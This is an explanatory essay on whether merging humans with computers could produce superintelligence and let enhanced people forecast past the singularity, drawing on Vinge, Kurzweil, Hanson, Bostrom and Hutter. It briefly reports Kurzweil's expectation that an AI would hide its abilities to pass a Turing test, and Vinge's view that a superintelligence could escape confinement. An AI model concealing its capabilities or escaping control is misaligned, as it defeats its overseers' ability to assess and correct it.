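# Human-computer merger as a route to the singularity, and whether enhanced humans could forecast beyond it

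## The proposal and the claims it joins

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which minds greater than today's human minds begin to drive change. Most writers on the subject expect those minds to be artificial intelligences. Others think humans could become the greater minds themselves, by joining their brains to computers or improving them biologically. Some of this second group also think that enhanced humans could forecast what happens beyond the singularity, even though unenhanced humans could not.

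The proposal combines several claims, some of which may be true even if others are false. Separating them requires some vocabulary, most of which comes from one short paper.

### Vinge's singularity and the four routes to it

The idea took its present form in *Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper that Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave at a NASA-sponsored symposium. Vinge argued that technology would soon create entities with greater-than-human intelligence, and that these entities would drive much faster progress, including the creation of still more intelligent entities on a still shorter time scale. His argument relies on an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection, which has to try each solution in the world. Humans can try solutions in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster.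 A mind that could do this much faster again would differ from humans roughly as humans differ from other animals. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge borrowed the word "singularity" from John von Neumann, who had spoken in the 1950s of accelerating progress approaching "some essential singularity". Von Neumann seems to have had ordinary technical progress in mind. For Vinge, the singularity requires a greater-than-human mind, without which the world would get only a glut of technical riches. He took the idea of runaway improvement from the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, the machine could design a better one, leading to what Good called an "intelligence explosion". Today the usual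 word for such a mind is superintelligence, which means a mind that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all domains. Good's definition covers only machines, but the modern one leaves open what the mind is made of, so it can include a human merged with a computer, as the proposal requires.

In a later talk, Vinge (2005) explained the mathematical analogy as a place where some regularity breaks down, and the physical one as a place where the rules change and what lies beyond is "intrinsically less knowable" than what came before. A singularity in either sense doesn't require any quantity to become infinite, and "less knowable" is a weaker claim than "unknowable".

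The 1993 paper names four ways in which the greater mind might arrive:

- Engineers build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, wake up as a superhuman entity.
- Interfaces between humans and computers become so intimate that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biological science improves the natural human intellect.

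Only intimate interfaces and improved biology would make an individual human superintelligent. The network is a halfway case, since its users would be part of the superintelligence. Vinge grouped the work on networks and interfaces under the name intelligence amplification, and added biology in his 2005 talk. The term now means raising human mental ability with tools, interfaces or biology, as opposed to building a separate machine mind. In *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for a London think tank, Eden (2016) found that every careful account of the singularity involves acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence, but that accounts differ on whether machines or enhanced humans become superintelligent. The machine version is usually presented as a threat and the human version as a triumph, and Eden blamed much of the confusion in the public debate on people who mix them up.

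Vinge thought amplifying human intelligence was very likely an easier route than building an AI from nothing, because in humans "the hardest development problems have already been solved". Someone amplifying a human starts with a working mind and doesn't have to work out what a human mind is and then build a machine that matches it. Amplification also happens without anyone aiming at a singularity, because every improvement in finding and sharing information adds a little to what people can do. Vinge guessed that even in 1993, a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could get top marks on any existing written intelligence test.

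This argument is good as far as reaching human level, because an engineer who starts with a working brain is already there. It is weaker on getting far above human level, where the brain may not help and could well get in the way, since nobody designed it for upgrades. Vinge's own remarks on wiring illustrate the problem. He thought a slow link into the brain was feasible because the brain could learn to use roughly placed electrodes, and he noted that even 100 bits per second would greatly help some stroke patients. Tapping the optic nerve might yield about a million bits per second, but engineers would have to know the fine architecture of vision and place a huge web of electrodes very precisely. He thought adding a fast new channel to the brain's existing paths would be vastly harder still. He suggested having the hardware in place while the brain forms in the embryo, starting with animals,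 but that would not help an adult who wants to merge.

### Faster minds and better minds

How far amplification would have to go depends on a distinction Vinge drew when discussing whether anyone could confine a superintelligence. He described a person locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would have a year to plan for about every 32 seconds the captors experienced, and would eventually escape. Vinge called this kind of advantage weak superhumanity, meaning a mind of human quality that runs faster.

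Strong superhumanity means a mind better in kind than a human one. Vinge admitted that it is hard to say what such a mind would be like, so he used the analogy of a dog's mind running at very high speed. He asked whether a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight. The expected answer is no, because there are thoughts a dog cannot have, however much time it is given.

The example is persuasive for dogs, but its application to humans is open to argument because humans write things down. People with much the same brains as their distant ancestors have worked out calculus and genetics by building on the results of earlier generations, which no single ancestor could have done in a lifetime. A fast human mind with a library might continue making such progress for a very long time. But if Vinge is right that some thoughts lie outside the human range altogether, people whom a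 merger only speeds up still couldn't have those thoughts, just as a faster dog couldn't have human ones. He believed that the best guesses about the world after the singularity come from thinking about strong superhumanity, and complained that many speculations assume the weak kind.

### Kurzweil's merger

Hopes for a close union of brain and computer are older than this vocabulary. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) hoped that the two would be coupled very tightly and together "think as no human brain has ever thought", though he conceded that machines alone would probably do most of the thinking in the distant future. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962) proposed treating a person and their tools as one system, pursuing the quickest improvements first, and using each gain in ability to achieve the next.

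The American inventor Ray Kurzweil has set out the fullest version of the proposal. Journalists still seek his views on the subject. Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) collected six views on the singularity, including those of Kurzweil and OpenAI's Sam Altman. *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) gives Kurzweil's current timetable.

Kurzweil predicts that by 2029, a date he has kept since 1999, an AI will pass a demanding form of the Turing test, in which judges question a hidden machine and hidden humans by text and try to tell which is which. He treats this as the arrival of human-level AI, though he expects that such a system will already be far beyond the best humans in most fields and will have to hide this to pass. Meanwhile, he expects simple brain-computer interfaces, devices that read signals from the brain or write signals into it, to enter daily life. In the 2030s,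 he predicts, engineers will use superhuman AI to help connect the upper layers of the neocortex (the part of the brain that does most higher thinking) to computers in the cloud. These computers will supply extra layers of "virtual neurons", which will allow more abstract thought than is possible with only the neurons that fit in a skull. *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of Kurzweil's earlier book, gives more of the mechanism, in which billions of nanobots, robots small enough to travel in the brain's capillaries, interact with the neurons there.

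Biological intelligence then stays at a roughly fixed capacity while the nonbiological part keeps growing, so the nonbiological part ends up doing most of the thinking. Kurzweil expects the cloud connection to bring thousands of times more capacity than the biological brain, and minds many millions of times larger by 2045. These dates are roughly consistent. He puts the doubling time for computing power per dollar at about sixteen months, and a thousandfold increase takes ten doublings, or a little over thirteen years. A link that opened in 2032 at a few thousand times the brain's capacity would therefore reach a few million times by 2045, but one that opened in 2039 would need a faster source of growth to reach that level by then.

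All of these figures measure computation. They don't show whether a millionfold increase in computing would give a millionfold increase in intelligence, or what that would even mean. In *The Six Epochs*, Kurzweil himself acknowledged that neither brain size nor computer capacity determines how intelligent something is.

Vinge recommended amplification as possibly the easier way to a superhuman mind, whereas in Kurzweil's schedule superhuman AI comes first and helps to build the interface. Kurzweil can still say that the singularity arrives with the merger, because he defines it as the vast expansion of human minds by joining with AI. In Vinge's sense, the singularity would already be under way when the merger began. The merger would then be a way for humans to catch up with minds already ahead of them, and it would have to be fast.

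### The argument in three premises

Vinge described science-fiction writers running into an "opaque wall across the future". The natural reply is in *The Six Epochs*, where Kurzweil wrote that technical growth will be so steep that it seems to tear the fabric of history, but only from the perspective of "unenhanced biological humanity". On this view, merging changes people's ability to understand. In the 2024 book he adds that people will enhance their cognition quickly enough to adapt as the transition happens.

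It helps to have a name for the wall. A prediction horizon is the time beyond which a given forecaster does no better than ignorance. Different forecasters may have different horizons, which is what the proposal needs. With its missing steps filled in, the argument looks like this:

1. **Enhancement.** Merger can lift human thought to the level of whatever drives change.
2. **Identity.** The being that results is still the person who went in, or at least still humanity.
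3. **Prediction.** A mind at that level can model what comes next.

So the prediction horizon binds only the unenhanced.

The conclusion depends on all three claims. If humans cannot be enhanced enough, none will come close to the minds that shape events after the singularity. If enhancement does not preserve identity, a successor may foresee the future clearly, but the original person will no longer exist. If prediction fails, merged humans may be brilliant and long-lived but no better than anyone else at foreseeing what happens.

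The enhancement premise requires humans to keep up with machines that are also improving. A person with a million times today's capacity would still be an onlooker if machines with no brain attached had a hundred million times. The biological share of the hybrid also shrinks: when the machine part has a million times the brain's capacity, the brain supplies about a millionth of the total. Supporters of the premise then have to explain why the hybrid should outperform, or even match, the same hardware without the brain. Evidence against the premise would include implants that restore lost abilities but never improve normal ones, drugs or genetic changes whose effects stay small, and teams of humans and machines that do no better than the machine alone. Good evidence for it would be a healthy volunteer who reasoned much better with an implant than with the same computer on a desk, or signs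 that interfaces are improving as fast as AI.

Vinge recommended amplification, but he also raised some of the sharpest doubts about whether a person's identity would survive it. He observed that a mind of fixed capacity could not live forever, because within a few millennia it would become a "repeating tape loop". It would have to grow to go on, and he wondered what fellow-feeling a mind that had grown enough could have with the one it started as. He also expected strongly superhuman minds to copy and merge pieces of themselves, which makes it unclear how many people are present. Kurzweil's answer in *The Six Epochs* is that future machines "will be human, even if they are not biological", because they carry on a civilization that already consists of humans and machines. That is a claim about humanity as a whole, and it could be true even if every individual now alive were lost. It also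 makes merger unnecessary, because if descent from human culture is enough to make a mind human, an AI built in an ordinary data center qualifies too.

The stronger version, on which the same person survives, has to be tested with thought experiments instead, because nobody has undergone such a merger. A case in which one person's mind continued equally well in two bodies would count against the premise, because the two resulting people could not both be the original. So would a convincing account in which the machine does the understanding and the brain only receives the results.

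The premise about prediction is the easiest to accept without noticing. Kurzweil used the word "adapt" in 2024, and Vinge hoped in 2005 that amplification might let researchers "keep up" as events approach the runaway. Both describe people who understand events as they happen. Foreseeing events is harder, and the runaway makes it harder still, because on Vinge's account superhuman minds go on to create minds greater than themselves. A merged human trying to predict that next generation would face much the same difficulty as an unenhanced human faces now.

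Faster thinking may also help forecasting less than it seems to. In *The Six Epochs*, Kurzweil imagines a thousand scientists who are each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and think a thousand times faster, so that one calendar year is like a millennium for them. But they would presumably also make something like a millennium's worth of discoveries in that year. Anyone forecasting the following year, including the scientists, would then have to see as far ahead as a thousand years at today's pace. Even if the scientists' forecasts covered more subjective time than today's forecasts do, they could cover less calendar time.

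Mathematicians would provide direct evidence against this premise if they showed that enormous gains in measurement and computing give only slightly more warning in systems like the ones that matter here. Experiments would do the same if they showed that more capable forecasters have a clear advantage over short periods but lose most of it over long ones.

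## The debate over whether the horizon depends on who is looking

The "opaque wall" was one of Vinge's milder descriptions. In *Singular Visionary*, a 1990s Wired interview, he said that the word "singularity" fits because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". When the interviewer then offered him a hypothetical round trip through time, Vinge chose to go fifty years forward, far enough for the singularity to have happened if his ideas were right, and thought he might return with profitable information. His answer suggests he thought he might understand some of the world beyond the singularity.

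He may not have been very serious, but his answer shows that "unknowable" is ambiguous. It could mean that people can't *follow* events, that is, understand them as they happen and in time to respond. It could mean that people can't *explain* events afterwards, even with a patient teacher. Or it could mean that people can't *predict* events any better than an uninformed guess would. A time traveller only needs to be able to explain events, but the argument for merger requires predicting them. People in this debate often defend one of these abilities and then draw a conclusion about another.

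Vinge's best-known comparison has the same problem. The philosopher Max More reprinted it in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* after Vinge's death in 2024. Vinge said that if a time machine brought Mark Twain to 1997, someone could explain to him in a day or two how the world works. A goldfish given the same lessons "would remain permanently clueless". In this comparison, people can understand ordinary progress as Twain could understand 1997, but the singularity would leave them in the goldfish's position.

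The comparison between Twain and the goldfish is about what each could understand if someone explained it. Twain could have understood the world of 1997 if somebody had shown it to him, but neither he nor anyone else in 1897 could have predicted what it would contain. His prediction horizon fell well short of a century, although nothing beyond it was too hard for him to understand. If enhancement turned every goldfish into a Twain, they would still have Twain's difficulty predicting the next hundred years.

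### The 1998 exchange

The economist Robin Hanson thought conversations about the singularity wandered too much for anyone to examine the idea properly. He therefore invited 34 people to comment specifically on Vinge's version for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998). Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to them. The debate then opened to anyone for two weeks on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology.

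Vinge noticed that, unlike his usual critics, most of these respondents accepted that somebody could build a machine equal to a human. They objected instead to his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

The programmer Hal Finney (1998) challenged the comparison with animals. Insects clearly don't understand people, but they may not understand anything, so their failure to understand people proves little. Finney asked instead whether an insect's working model of the world works about as well for humans as for everything else, and often it does. A butterfly flees from large animals, which is the right response to a child with a net, and lice and cockroaches have thrived around people. Finney concluded that people could predict some of what posthumans do, at a level of description people can manage, without coming close to understanding their thoughts.

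This argument is unusual in the exchange because it is about prediction, and it is correct but limited. Cockroaches got their model of humans from natural selection, as many with less successful habits died. The model works while people keep behaving as they did before, but fails when they do something new, such as inventing an insecticide. Humans meeting a superintelligence for the first time would have no such history of trial and error.

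Hanson raised a different objection to Vinge's goldfish comparison, which assumes that every creature is incomprehensible to those far enough below it in intelligence. On Hanson's account, the goldfish fails to understand because it cannot think abstractly about anything. Theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between narrow systems and general ones, and a general system can eventually understand almost anything if somebody explains it in enough detail. Humans are already general systems. The best account of future minds might need concepts that nobody has yet, but Hanson saw no reason why people couldn't develop or learn them. He pointed to how much researchers had learned about quantum computers in a few years of serious work.

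Damien Sullivan, another commentator, made a similar argument about hardware. A computer with 16 megabytes of memory differs in size from one with 4 kilobytes, but both differ in kind from a wristwatch. He thought that believing in a second such gap, somewhere above humans, was a matter of faith.

These arguments support the claim that superhuman thoughts could be explained to humans much more strongly than the claim that humans could follow them step by step. Kurzweil (2005), in *A singularity q + a*, put the work of a human brain at about ten quadrillion calculations per second. Someone doing one calculation per second with a pencil would need more than 300 million years to retrace one second of that work. But good explanations leave out most of the steps, and a physicist can explain an engine without tracking its molecules. Hanson and Vinge's real disagreement is over whether superhuman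 thoughts have short explanations of that kind, and the generality of human language doesn't settle it.

A contributor to an earlier mailing-list thread, *Re: The Singularity* (July 1998), accepted the delay. Detailed understanding might be obsolete by the time it came, like an old chip cracking a code whose keys change every day, "but it would still be understanding". The contributor also argued that failing to predict the future would be nothing new, since people in 1798 had no idea how 1898 would turn out, but thought Vinge was worried about something worse, that people would be unable even to imagine the possibilities.

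Hanson thought people could imagine them well enough. He saw no sharp horizon, only a view that fades into "a fog of possibilities, as usual". Forecasts in a fog get worse with distance and may eventually become worthless, so his picture still allows for a prediction horizon, but "as usual" rules out a special one that appears because a superintelligence has arrived. He also complained that "unknowable" had become a mental block, and that Vinge's fans were telling people off for trying to think past it.

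Vinge conceded quite a lot. He restated his position as two claims: that superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues for some years, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. He admitted he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. He still intuitively favored the strong claim, but found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible, partly because the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no bigger than a human's.

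Hanson found this exasperating. He decided that by "singularity" Vinge meant little more than that big changes will come when superhumans do, and wrote to the list, "O.K. Uncle." Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also took part, summed up the two-week debate in a parody of the King James Bible in which the singularity appears to each man "after the profession of he who saw it".

Hanson had a point, because it is hard to say what would refute the milder claim. But the milder claim does change the argument, because how much "less understandable" the future becomes can differ from one observer to another, whereas "completely unknowable" applies to everybody, or at least to every human.

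### A horizon that moves with the observer

Alexander Chislenko, one of the thirteen commentators, wanted to replace the word "singularity" with "Concept Horizon", because a horizon implies an observer. The horizon would lie at a different point for each person, and nobody would ever quite reach it. He added that for most people it was already here, because the development of civilization depended on an interplay of ideas and technologies that nobody could model well and most people had never tried to model. He thought more and faster machines would leave them about as confused as before.

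Michael Lorrey drew this as a curve on which observers always place themselves at the "human" point, with animals behind them and superhumans ahead. As they advance, they see further up the curve, so they never feel they have become the superhumans. On this view, nobody reaches the singularity because it recedes as they advance.

Sullivan applied the idea to people already working in technology. He thought it "unsupported and implausible" that even the people causing the change would be unable to follow events, because they revise their picture of the world as they go. Progress looks bewildering to anyone who imagines staying the same while it happens, as the arrival of modern humans might have looked to a chimpanzee.

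Sullivan's claim is about following new developments, and history supports it, since somebody has always understood each invention when it appeared. But that understanding may be spread very thin. In a later post to the list, Sullivan repeated the saying that no one person can fully understand a Boeing 747. Thousands of people each understand a part of it. History also can't test the case that matters here, because until recently the minds at the cutting edge were all human. If machines are moving that edge faster than any human can read, someone who is merely keen and well informed can't stay there without the enhancement that merger is supposed to provide.

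Vinge conceded to Lorrey that someone who became greater than human would regard the singularity "more properly as a horizon", and that people with augmented minds might take the change in stride. But he kept the word "singularity" for two reasons. Ordinary human flexibility could deal with past horizons, but he expected this change to be more like the difference between a chimpanzee and a human. He also thought that calling it a horizon assumes that the same traveller reaches it and carries on. One could call a child an enhanced four-cell embryo, but Vinge didn't think it natural to say that the embryo's horizon had moved. His concession therefore helps the merger argument only if the enhanced being is still the same person.

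Kurzweil went further by defining the singularity relative to the observer. In his 2005 answers, the singularity comes when technical progress is so fast that "unenhanced human intelligence will be unable to follow it". This fits his description of the rupture in history as the view of "unenhanced biological humanity". Marcus Hutter later made a similar distinction between insiders, who take part in an intelligence explosion, and outsiders, who watch it.

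In the dialogue *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (More and Kurzweil, 2002), Kurzweil reasoned that people would become better able to understand change by connecting themselves closely with technology, so changes that nobody could follow today "may very well be comprehensible when they occur". He thought that at any time someone would be able to understand the changes under way, though that someone might be a superintelligence at the cutting edge.

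This is a reasonable argument that enhanced humans could follow changes, since people who have merged with the machines making the changes are well placed to know what is going on. It is a much weaker argument that they could predict changes, because prediction requires knowing about them before they occur, not "when they occur". The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can know today what people will discover only tomorrow. An enhanced engineer who could describe next year's decisive invention in full detail would have invented it already, and would then have to predict whatever came after it. This argument doesn't rule out less detailed forecasts, but unenhanced people can sometimes make those too.

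Kurzweil's "someone" is also less reassuring than it first appears, because it could be a machine at the edge. His statement would then be true even if no human, merged or not, understood the change.

More added a distinction between how many years ahead people can foresee and the latest date they can foresee. As progress accelerates, the number of years shrinks, but the date keeps getting later because people are themselves moving forward in time. The horizon can therefore come closer and move away at the same time.

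Kurzweil's claim that the rate of progress doubles every decade can illustrate this. In 2000, a forecaster who can foresee as much change as twenty years would bring at that year's pace sees about twelve and a half years ahead, to 2012. In 2040, when the pace is sixteen times as fast, the same skill reaches a little more than one year ahead, to 2041. The horizon is 29 years later on the calendar but more than eleven years closer to the forecaster. To see as far ahead as before, the forecaster would have to foresee sixteen times as much change. Enhancement therefore has to increase the amount of change people can foresee as fast as it speeds up the world, just to keep the horizon at the same distance.

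Kurzweil's dialogue with More also contains mathematics that bears on whether the horizon can be relative to the observer. In the model, knowledge of how to build computers (*W*) accumulates at a rate equal to the available computing power (*V*), so d*W*/d*t* = *V*. Kurzweil first assumed that computing power is proportional to knowledge, which makes *W* grow exponentially but stay finite at every date. The roboticist Hans Moravec objected that independent innovations multiply each other's effects. He suggested *V* = e^*W*, which makes both quantities infinite at a finite date.

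The two men agreed that Moravec's law was too steep and Kurzweil's too shallow, and looked for the weakest assumption that would still give an infinity. The assumption *V* = *W*² is enough. They placed the border somewhere between *W* and *W*², but it can be placed more exactly. If *V* = *W*^*p* and *W* starts at 1, knowledge becomes infinite at time 1/(*p* − 1) for any *p* above 1, which is one unit of time for *p* = 2 and ten for *p* = 1.1. If *p* is 1 or below, knowledge stays finite at all times.

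Kurzweil saw that if change became infinite at some date, that date would be a barrier for every observer. Neither enhanced nor unenhanced forecasters could use the equation beyond it. A horizon that depends on the observer therefore requires exponential growth, which Kurzweil and More called a "surge". Kurzweil simply assumed that real growth would stop short of infinity. That assumption is reasonable, since an infinity in a model of computers usually means that the model no longer describes them. But he pointed out that whether a model produces exponential or infinite growth depends on rather subtle differences in its assumptions. Neither set of equations includes a term for forecasting ability.

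Timing is also a problem. In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge contrasted a soft takeoff, lasting years, with a hard one that might take less than 100 hours and give no obvious warning. He hoped that amplified researchers could keep up, but this would be little help to people who had not begun to enhance themselves when a hard takeoff started. Enhancement might in principle move their horizon, but they would have less than a week to enhance themselves.

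Of those who argued for a moving horizon, Chislenko came closest to claiming that enhancement improves prediction. He suggested that research conglomerates might build increasingly accurate models of the whole system and predict its behavior better than anyone had before. He gave no reason, however, to expect the models to improve faster than the system became more complicated. He also doubted that raw computing power would be enough. Giving a program that models an insect a million times more memory and speed, he wrote, would produce "a lot of very fast insects".

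### Forecasts that need no enhancement

The physicist Michael Nielsen considered something predictable if people have some reason not to give every possible outcome the same probability. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody was certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but it was still right to think it very likely. By this definition, forecasters reach the prediction horizon only when they have no reason to think any outcome more likely than another, so anyone who can rule out some futures hasn't reached it.

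Physics rules out quite a few conceivable technologies. Special relativity implies that anyone who could send signals faster than light could also send them into the past, which is a strong reason to think nobody ever will. Quantum mechanics forbids a machine that copies unknown quantum states. Physicists noticed this only in 1982, though they had known the necessary facts since the 1920s. Nielsen took this as a sign that people could learn much more about the limits on future technology without new physics and without knowing what the technology would be. Vinge had once suggested that after the singularity, any goal might be attainable if humans could state it and measure success. He granted that Nielsen had found good counterexamples.

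Nielsen's other source of limits was computational complexity, the study of how much time and memory a problem requires. His example was the Succinct Circuit Value problem, which asks for the output of an enormous circuit given only a short description of it. He wrote that researchers had proved it impossible to solve efficiently on an ordinary or quantum computer. This is a theorem for ordinary computers, but he overstated the quantum result. In 1998 nobody had proved it even for ordinary computers that make random choices, and a quantum computer can do anything those can.

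He also complained that virtually none of the important questions in the field had been answered. Some now have been. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that on October 6 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, along with a version for the proof-checking program Lean. The result implies that for many optimization problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is NP-hard, meaning at least as difficult as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. OpenAI also proved that random choices add no power to computation with very little memory (written L = BPL).

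The first result would limit any superintelligence if P differs from NP, meaning that some problems whose answers can be checked quickly can't be solved quickly. Nielsen had listed that question too, and the new proofs don't settle it, but they do give a small example of the difference between explaining and predicting. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof uses a completely new construction. A specialist could see what the machine had done and recognize it as new, although specialists had not found it themselves.

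Limits of this sort apply to every observer. A merged human would have no advantage in knowing that signals can't outrun light, and couldn't send one that did. But forecasts based on such limits leave out most of what people want to know. Nielsen wasn't sure that anyone could say much about how social, political and economic institutions would develop after a dominant AI arrived, given how badly people already forecast them.

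Kurzweil was more confident about large-scale forecasts. In his 2005 answers he agreed that nobody can reliably predict which project or company will succeed, but he compared technology to a gas, whose temperature and pressure follow simple laws even though nobody can predict the path of a single molecule. If that is right, unenhanced people can already make the important forecasts, and Kurzweil's own dates are meant to be examples. Gases are predictable in this way because they contain so many molecules and no single one matters. The analogy would be much weaker in a world where one superintelligence, or a handful, made most of the important decisions.

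The philosopher Nick Bostrom complained that people were using the word "singularity" for three claims: that progress becomes almost vertical, that superintelligence arrives, and that what follows is unpredictable. The first two could be true even if the third were false. He considered the third a very strong claim, because it means that people not only don't know what the later world will be like but can't find out. Anyone who believed this would also have no reason to prefer one route to the singularity over another, since they couldn't say anything about where either would lead.

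Bostrom's own forecasts started from goals. Beings with very advanced technology could make the world fit their values, so someone who knew those values could work out roughly what the world would become. Only a few sets of values might be plausible candidates, namely those of the people with the most influence when the first superintelligence is built. Each set would define an end state containing as much as possible of whatever those people valued, and once events were heading toward one of these states, they would continue until they reached it. Bostrom called this the track hypothesis. He added that almost any of these futures would include a wave of colonization spreading through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several independent agents were competing, he argued, one could also use economic reasoning to predict some of their behavior.

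If he was right, the distant future could be easier to predict than the years just after the singularity, much as you can predict that a marble will end up at the bottom of a bowl without knowing its path. A prediction horizon defined as a single date can't describe this. Bostrom also admitted that someone might correctly predict a universe arranged to contain as much pleasure as possible, yet be unable to work out what that arrangement is or imagine living in it.

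The argument is weakest where it infers the superintelligence's values from its creators' values. In 1998 Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence would have the values of its creators unless they made a serious mistake. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) has chapters on how hard that mistake is to avoid. If the mistake is likely, a forecaster has to consider many more tracks than the ones people would choose.

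The hypothesis is also less suited to merged humans than to machines. Bostrom thought that a superintelligence would keep its fundamental values, and that the tendency of clever beings to outgrow their original purposes was at most a law of human psychology. A merged person would have a human psychology, at least at first. If that person's values changed over a very long life, as Vinge's doubts about long-lived minds suggest they might, nobody could use the person's values today to predict where the later ones would lead.

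### *The Age of Em* as a worked example

In July 1998, before the organized exchange, Hanson offered the mailing list one of his papers as an example of mathematical prediction beyond the singularity. Dan Clemmensen (1998) enjoyed it but objected that it began from "reasonable but unsupported assumptions" about how a superintelligence would be built and what it would want. Hanson later made a much longer attempt in his book *The Age of Em* (2016), which describes a society of "ems", computer models of particular human brains detailed enough to behave as those brains would.

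Hanson assumed that ems would arrive before any other kind of human-level AI, and that people would be able to copy them long before they could understand or redesign them. He then applied standard results from economics, physics and the social sciences. Since anyone can copy an em cheaply, competition drives wages down to about the cost of running one. Employers copy the most productive people, so most ems descend from a few hundred originals. A typical em thinks about a thousand times faster than a human, and ems crowd into a few dense cities because at that speed even short communication delays are a nuisance. The economy doubles about every month. Hanson also worked out what this would mean for friendship, law, religion and retirement.

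So an unenhanced person can imagine possibilities beyond the threshold in detail, even too much detail for some readers, but may not be able to predict which will occur. Hanson made modest claims for his analysis, which he expected to be useful in at least 30 percent of the futures that met his assumptions and at least 10 percent of futures overall.

The blogger Scott Alexander doubted that ems would come first. He also thought Hanson's book was not strange enough, because people who could run minds as software would soon find ways to alter them, and evidence about ordinary humans would then stop applying. Hanson had assumed in the book that brains are so complicated and poorly understood that early attempts to improve them would achieve only small changes. The economist Bryan Caplan accepted human-like ems for the sake of argument but expected their owners to select for extreme docility,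 which would make the em world a slave society. Hanson replied that the most productive people in complicated jobs today aren't especially docile. Their dispute shows Hanson's method at its best, because two economists could use evidence from existing labor markets to argue about a posthuman one.

The first assumption has fared worse. Hanson had asked AI researchers how far their subfields had come toward human-level ability in the previous twenty years. A typical answer was 5 to 10 percent, so he calculated that they would need two to four more centuries. Ten years after the book appeared, AI systems write most of the code at the leading laboratories, and nobody has emulated a human brain. The book may still be a good account of what ems would do. But a forecast of what will happen also has to get the starting conditions right, and Hanson couldn't work those out from his general knowledge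 of economics.

Even in the book, Hanson's forecast had a horizon. He thought the age of em might last only a year or two by the calendar, and he didn't try to say what would replace it. An em running a thousand times faster than a human would experience that period as a thousand years or more. It could follow the whole age from the inside and explain it afterwards, but it would have to predict what came next with much the same kind of mind as Hanson's.

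## What mathematics says about the reach of a better forecaster

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter imagined software minds in a virtual world whose computers keep improving. If the extra computing power sped up the minds and their surroundings by the same factor, the inhabitants couldn't tell, because their thoughts would speed up as much as their clocks. They would notice only if they could see the outside world, which would seem to slow down. The same is true of an em who thinks a thousand times faster than a human in a society that also runs a thousand times faster.

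Hutter borrowed a scenario from Yudkowsky in which computing speed doubles after every two years of research, and the researchers are themselves programs running on the faster computers. The doublings take two years, then one year, then six months by an outside clock, so infinitely many fit into four years. Each doubling still takes two years for the researchers. A researcher who could forecast ten years ahead at the start can still forecast ten years ahead in virtual time, but once the virtual world runs a thousand times faster, those ten years pass in less than four days outside.

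Speeding up everyone equally does not improve foresight. Speeding up one mind while its surroundings stay slow is different, and closer to what someone buying a brain implant would hope for. Hutter thought such a mind would make better-reasoned decisions, because it could think longer about each observation. But it would get fewer observations per hour of thought, and he suspected there might be a limit to how much anyone can do with limited information.

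At first, outsiders could record what the insiders do and study it in slow motion, though they would fall further behind all the time. Eventually their recording equipment would be too slow, and they could measure only coarse statistics. Hutter supported this with a result from information theory. An advanced society has good reasons to compress its data, and maximally compressed data look exactly like random noise because every pattern that would allow a shorter description has been removed.

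This helps to explain why outsiders wouldn't understand the insiders, but it doesn't give the insiders any special power to predict. An insider with the right decoder can read the compressed data, but nobody can reliably predict the next digit from the earlier ones, because any rule for doing so would be a leftover pattern that the compressor could have removed. Compression also wouldn't hide everything from outsiders, who could still see how much matter and energy the computers were using.

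Hutter concluded that an intelligence explosion could happen without anyone observing it. Insiders who speed up along with their world would notice nothing, and outsiders would lose track of events before they could recognize an explosion. He called these scenarios caricatures, since an actual virtual society would mix faster and slower minds, but he thought his conclusion would still hold. It is less obvious for a mixed society, because a slow insider could compare itself with a fast one.

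### How quickly small errors grow

Weather forecasting is a good field for studying how predictions improve with better data and more computing, because forecasters find out every day how accurate they were.

A forecaster starts with a measurement of the present that is wrong by a small amount, *δ*. In a chaotic system very small errors grow exponentially, a standard result on which *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* (2026) builds. After a time *t*, the error is *δ*e^(*λt*), where *λ* is its growth rate. The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches *Δ*, the largest error the forecaster can tolerate. Setting the two equal and solving for the time gives the prediction horizon:

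*T* = (1/*λ*) ln(*Δ*/*δ*)

The forecast horizon depends on the logarithm of the measurement error, so multiplying the precision only adds to the horizon. If errors double every two days, *λ* is about 0.35 per day, and a measurement a thousand times better adds ln(1000)/0.35, or about 20 days. The next thousandfold improvement adds another 20. Kurzweil's merged humans, with minds many millions of times larger than today's, would gain about seven weeks if they could turn all that capacity into precision. They probably couldn't, because computing needs grow faster than precision. Halving the spacing of a three-dimensional grid takes eight times as many points and usually twice as many time steps, or about sixteen times as much computing.

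Under the formula, a forecaster who measures precisely enough can still reach any horizon. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed that some systems can't be forecast beyond a fixed horizon, however small the measurement error. The physicist Tim Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, contrasted this with Lorenz's more famous 1963 model, which has only three equations and does obey the formula. Real weather contains motions of many sizes, and errors in the smaller ones grow faster. Errors in a low-pressure system double about every three days, but those in a single cloud double sooner, and those in the eddies inside the cloud sooner still.

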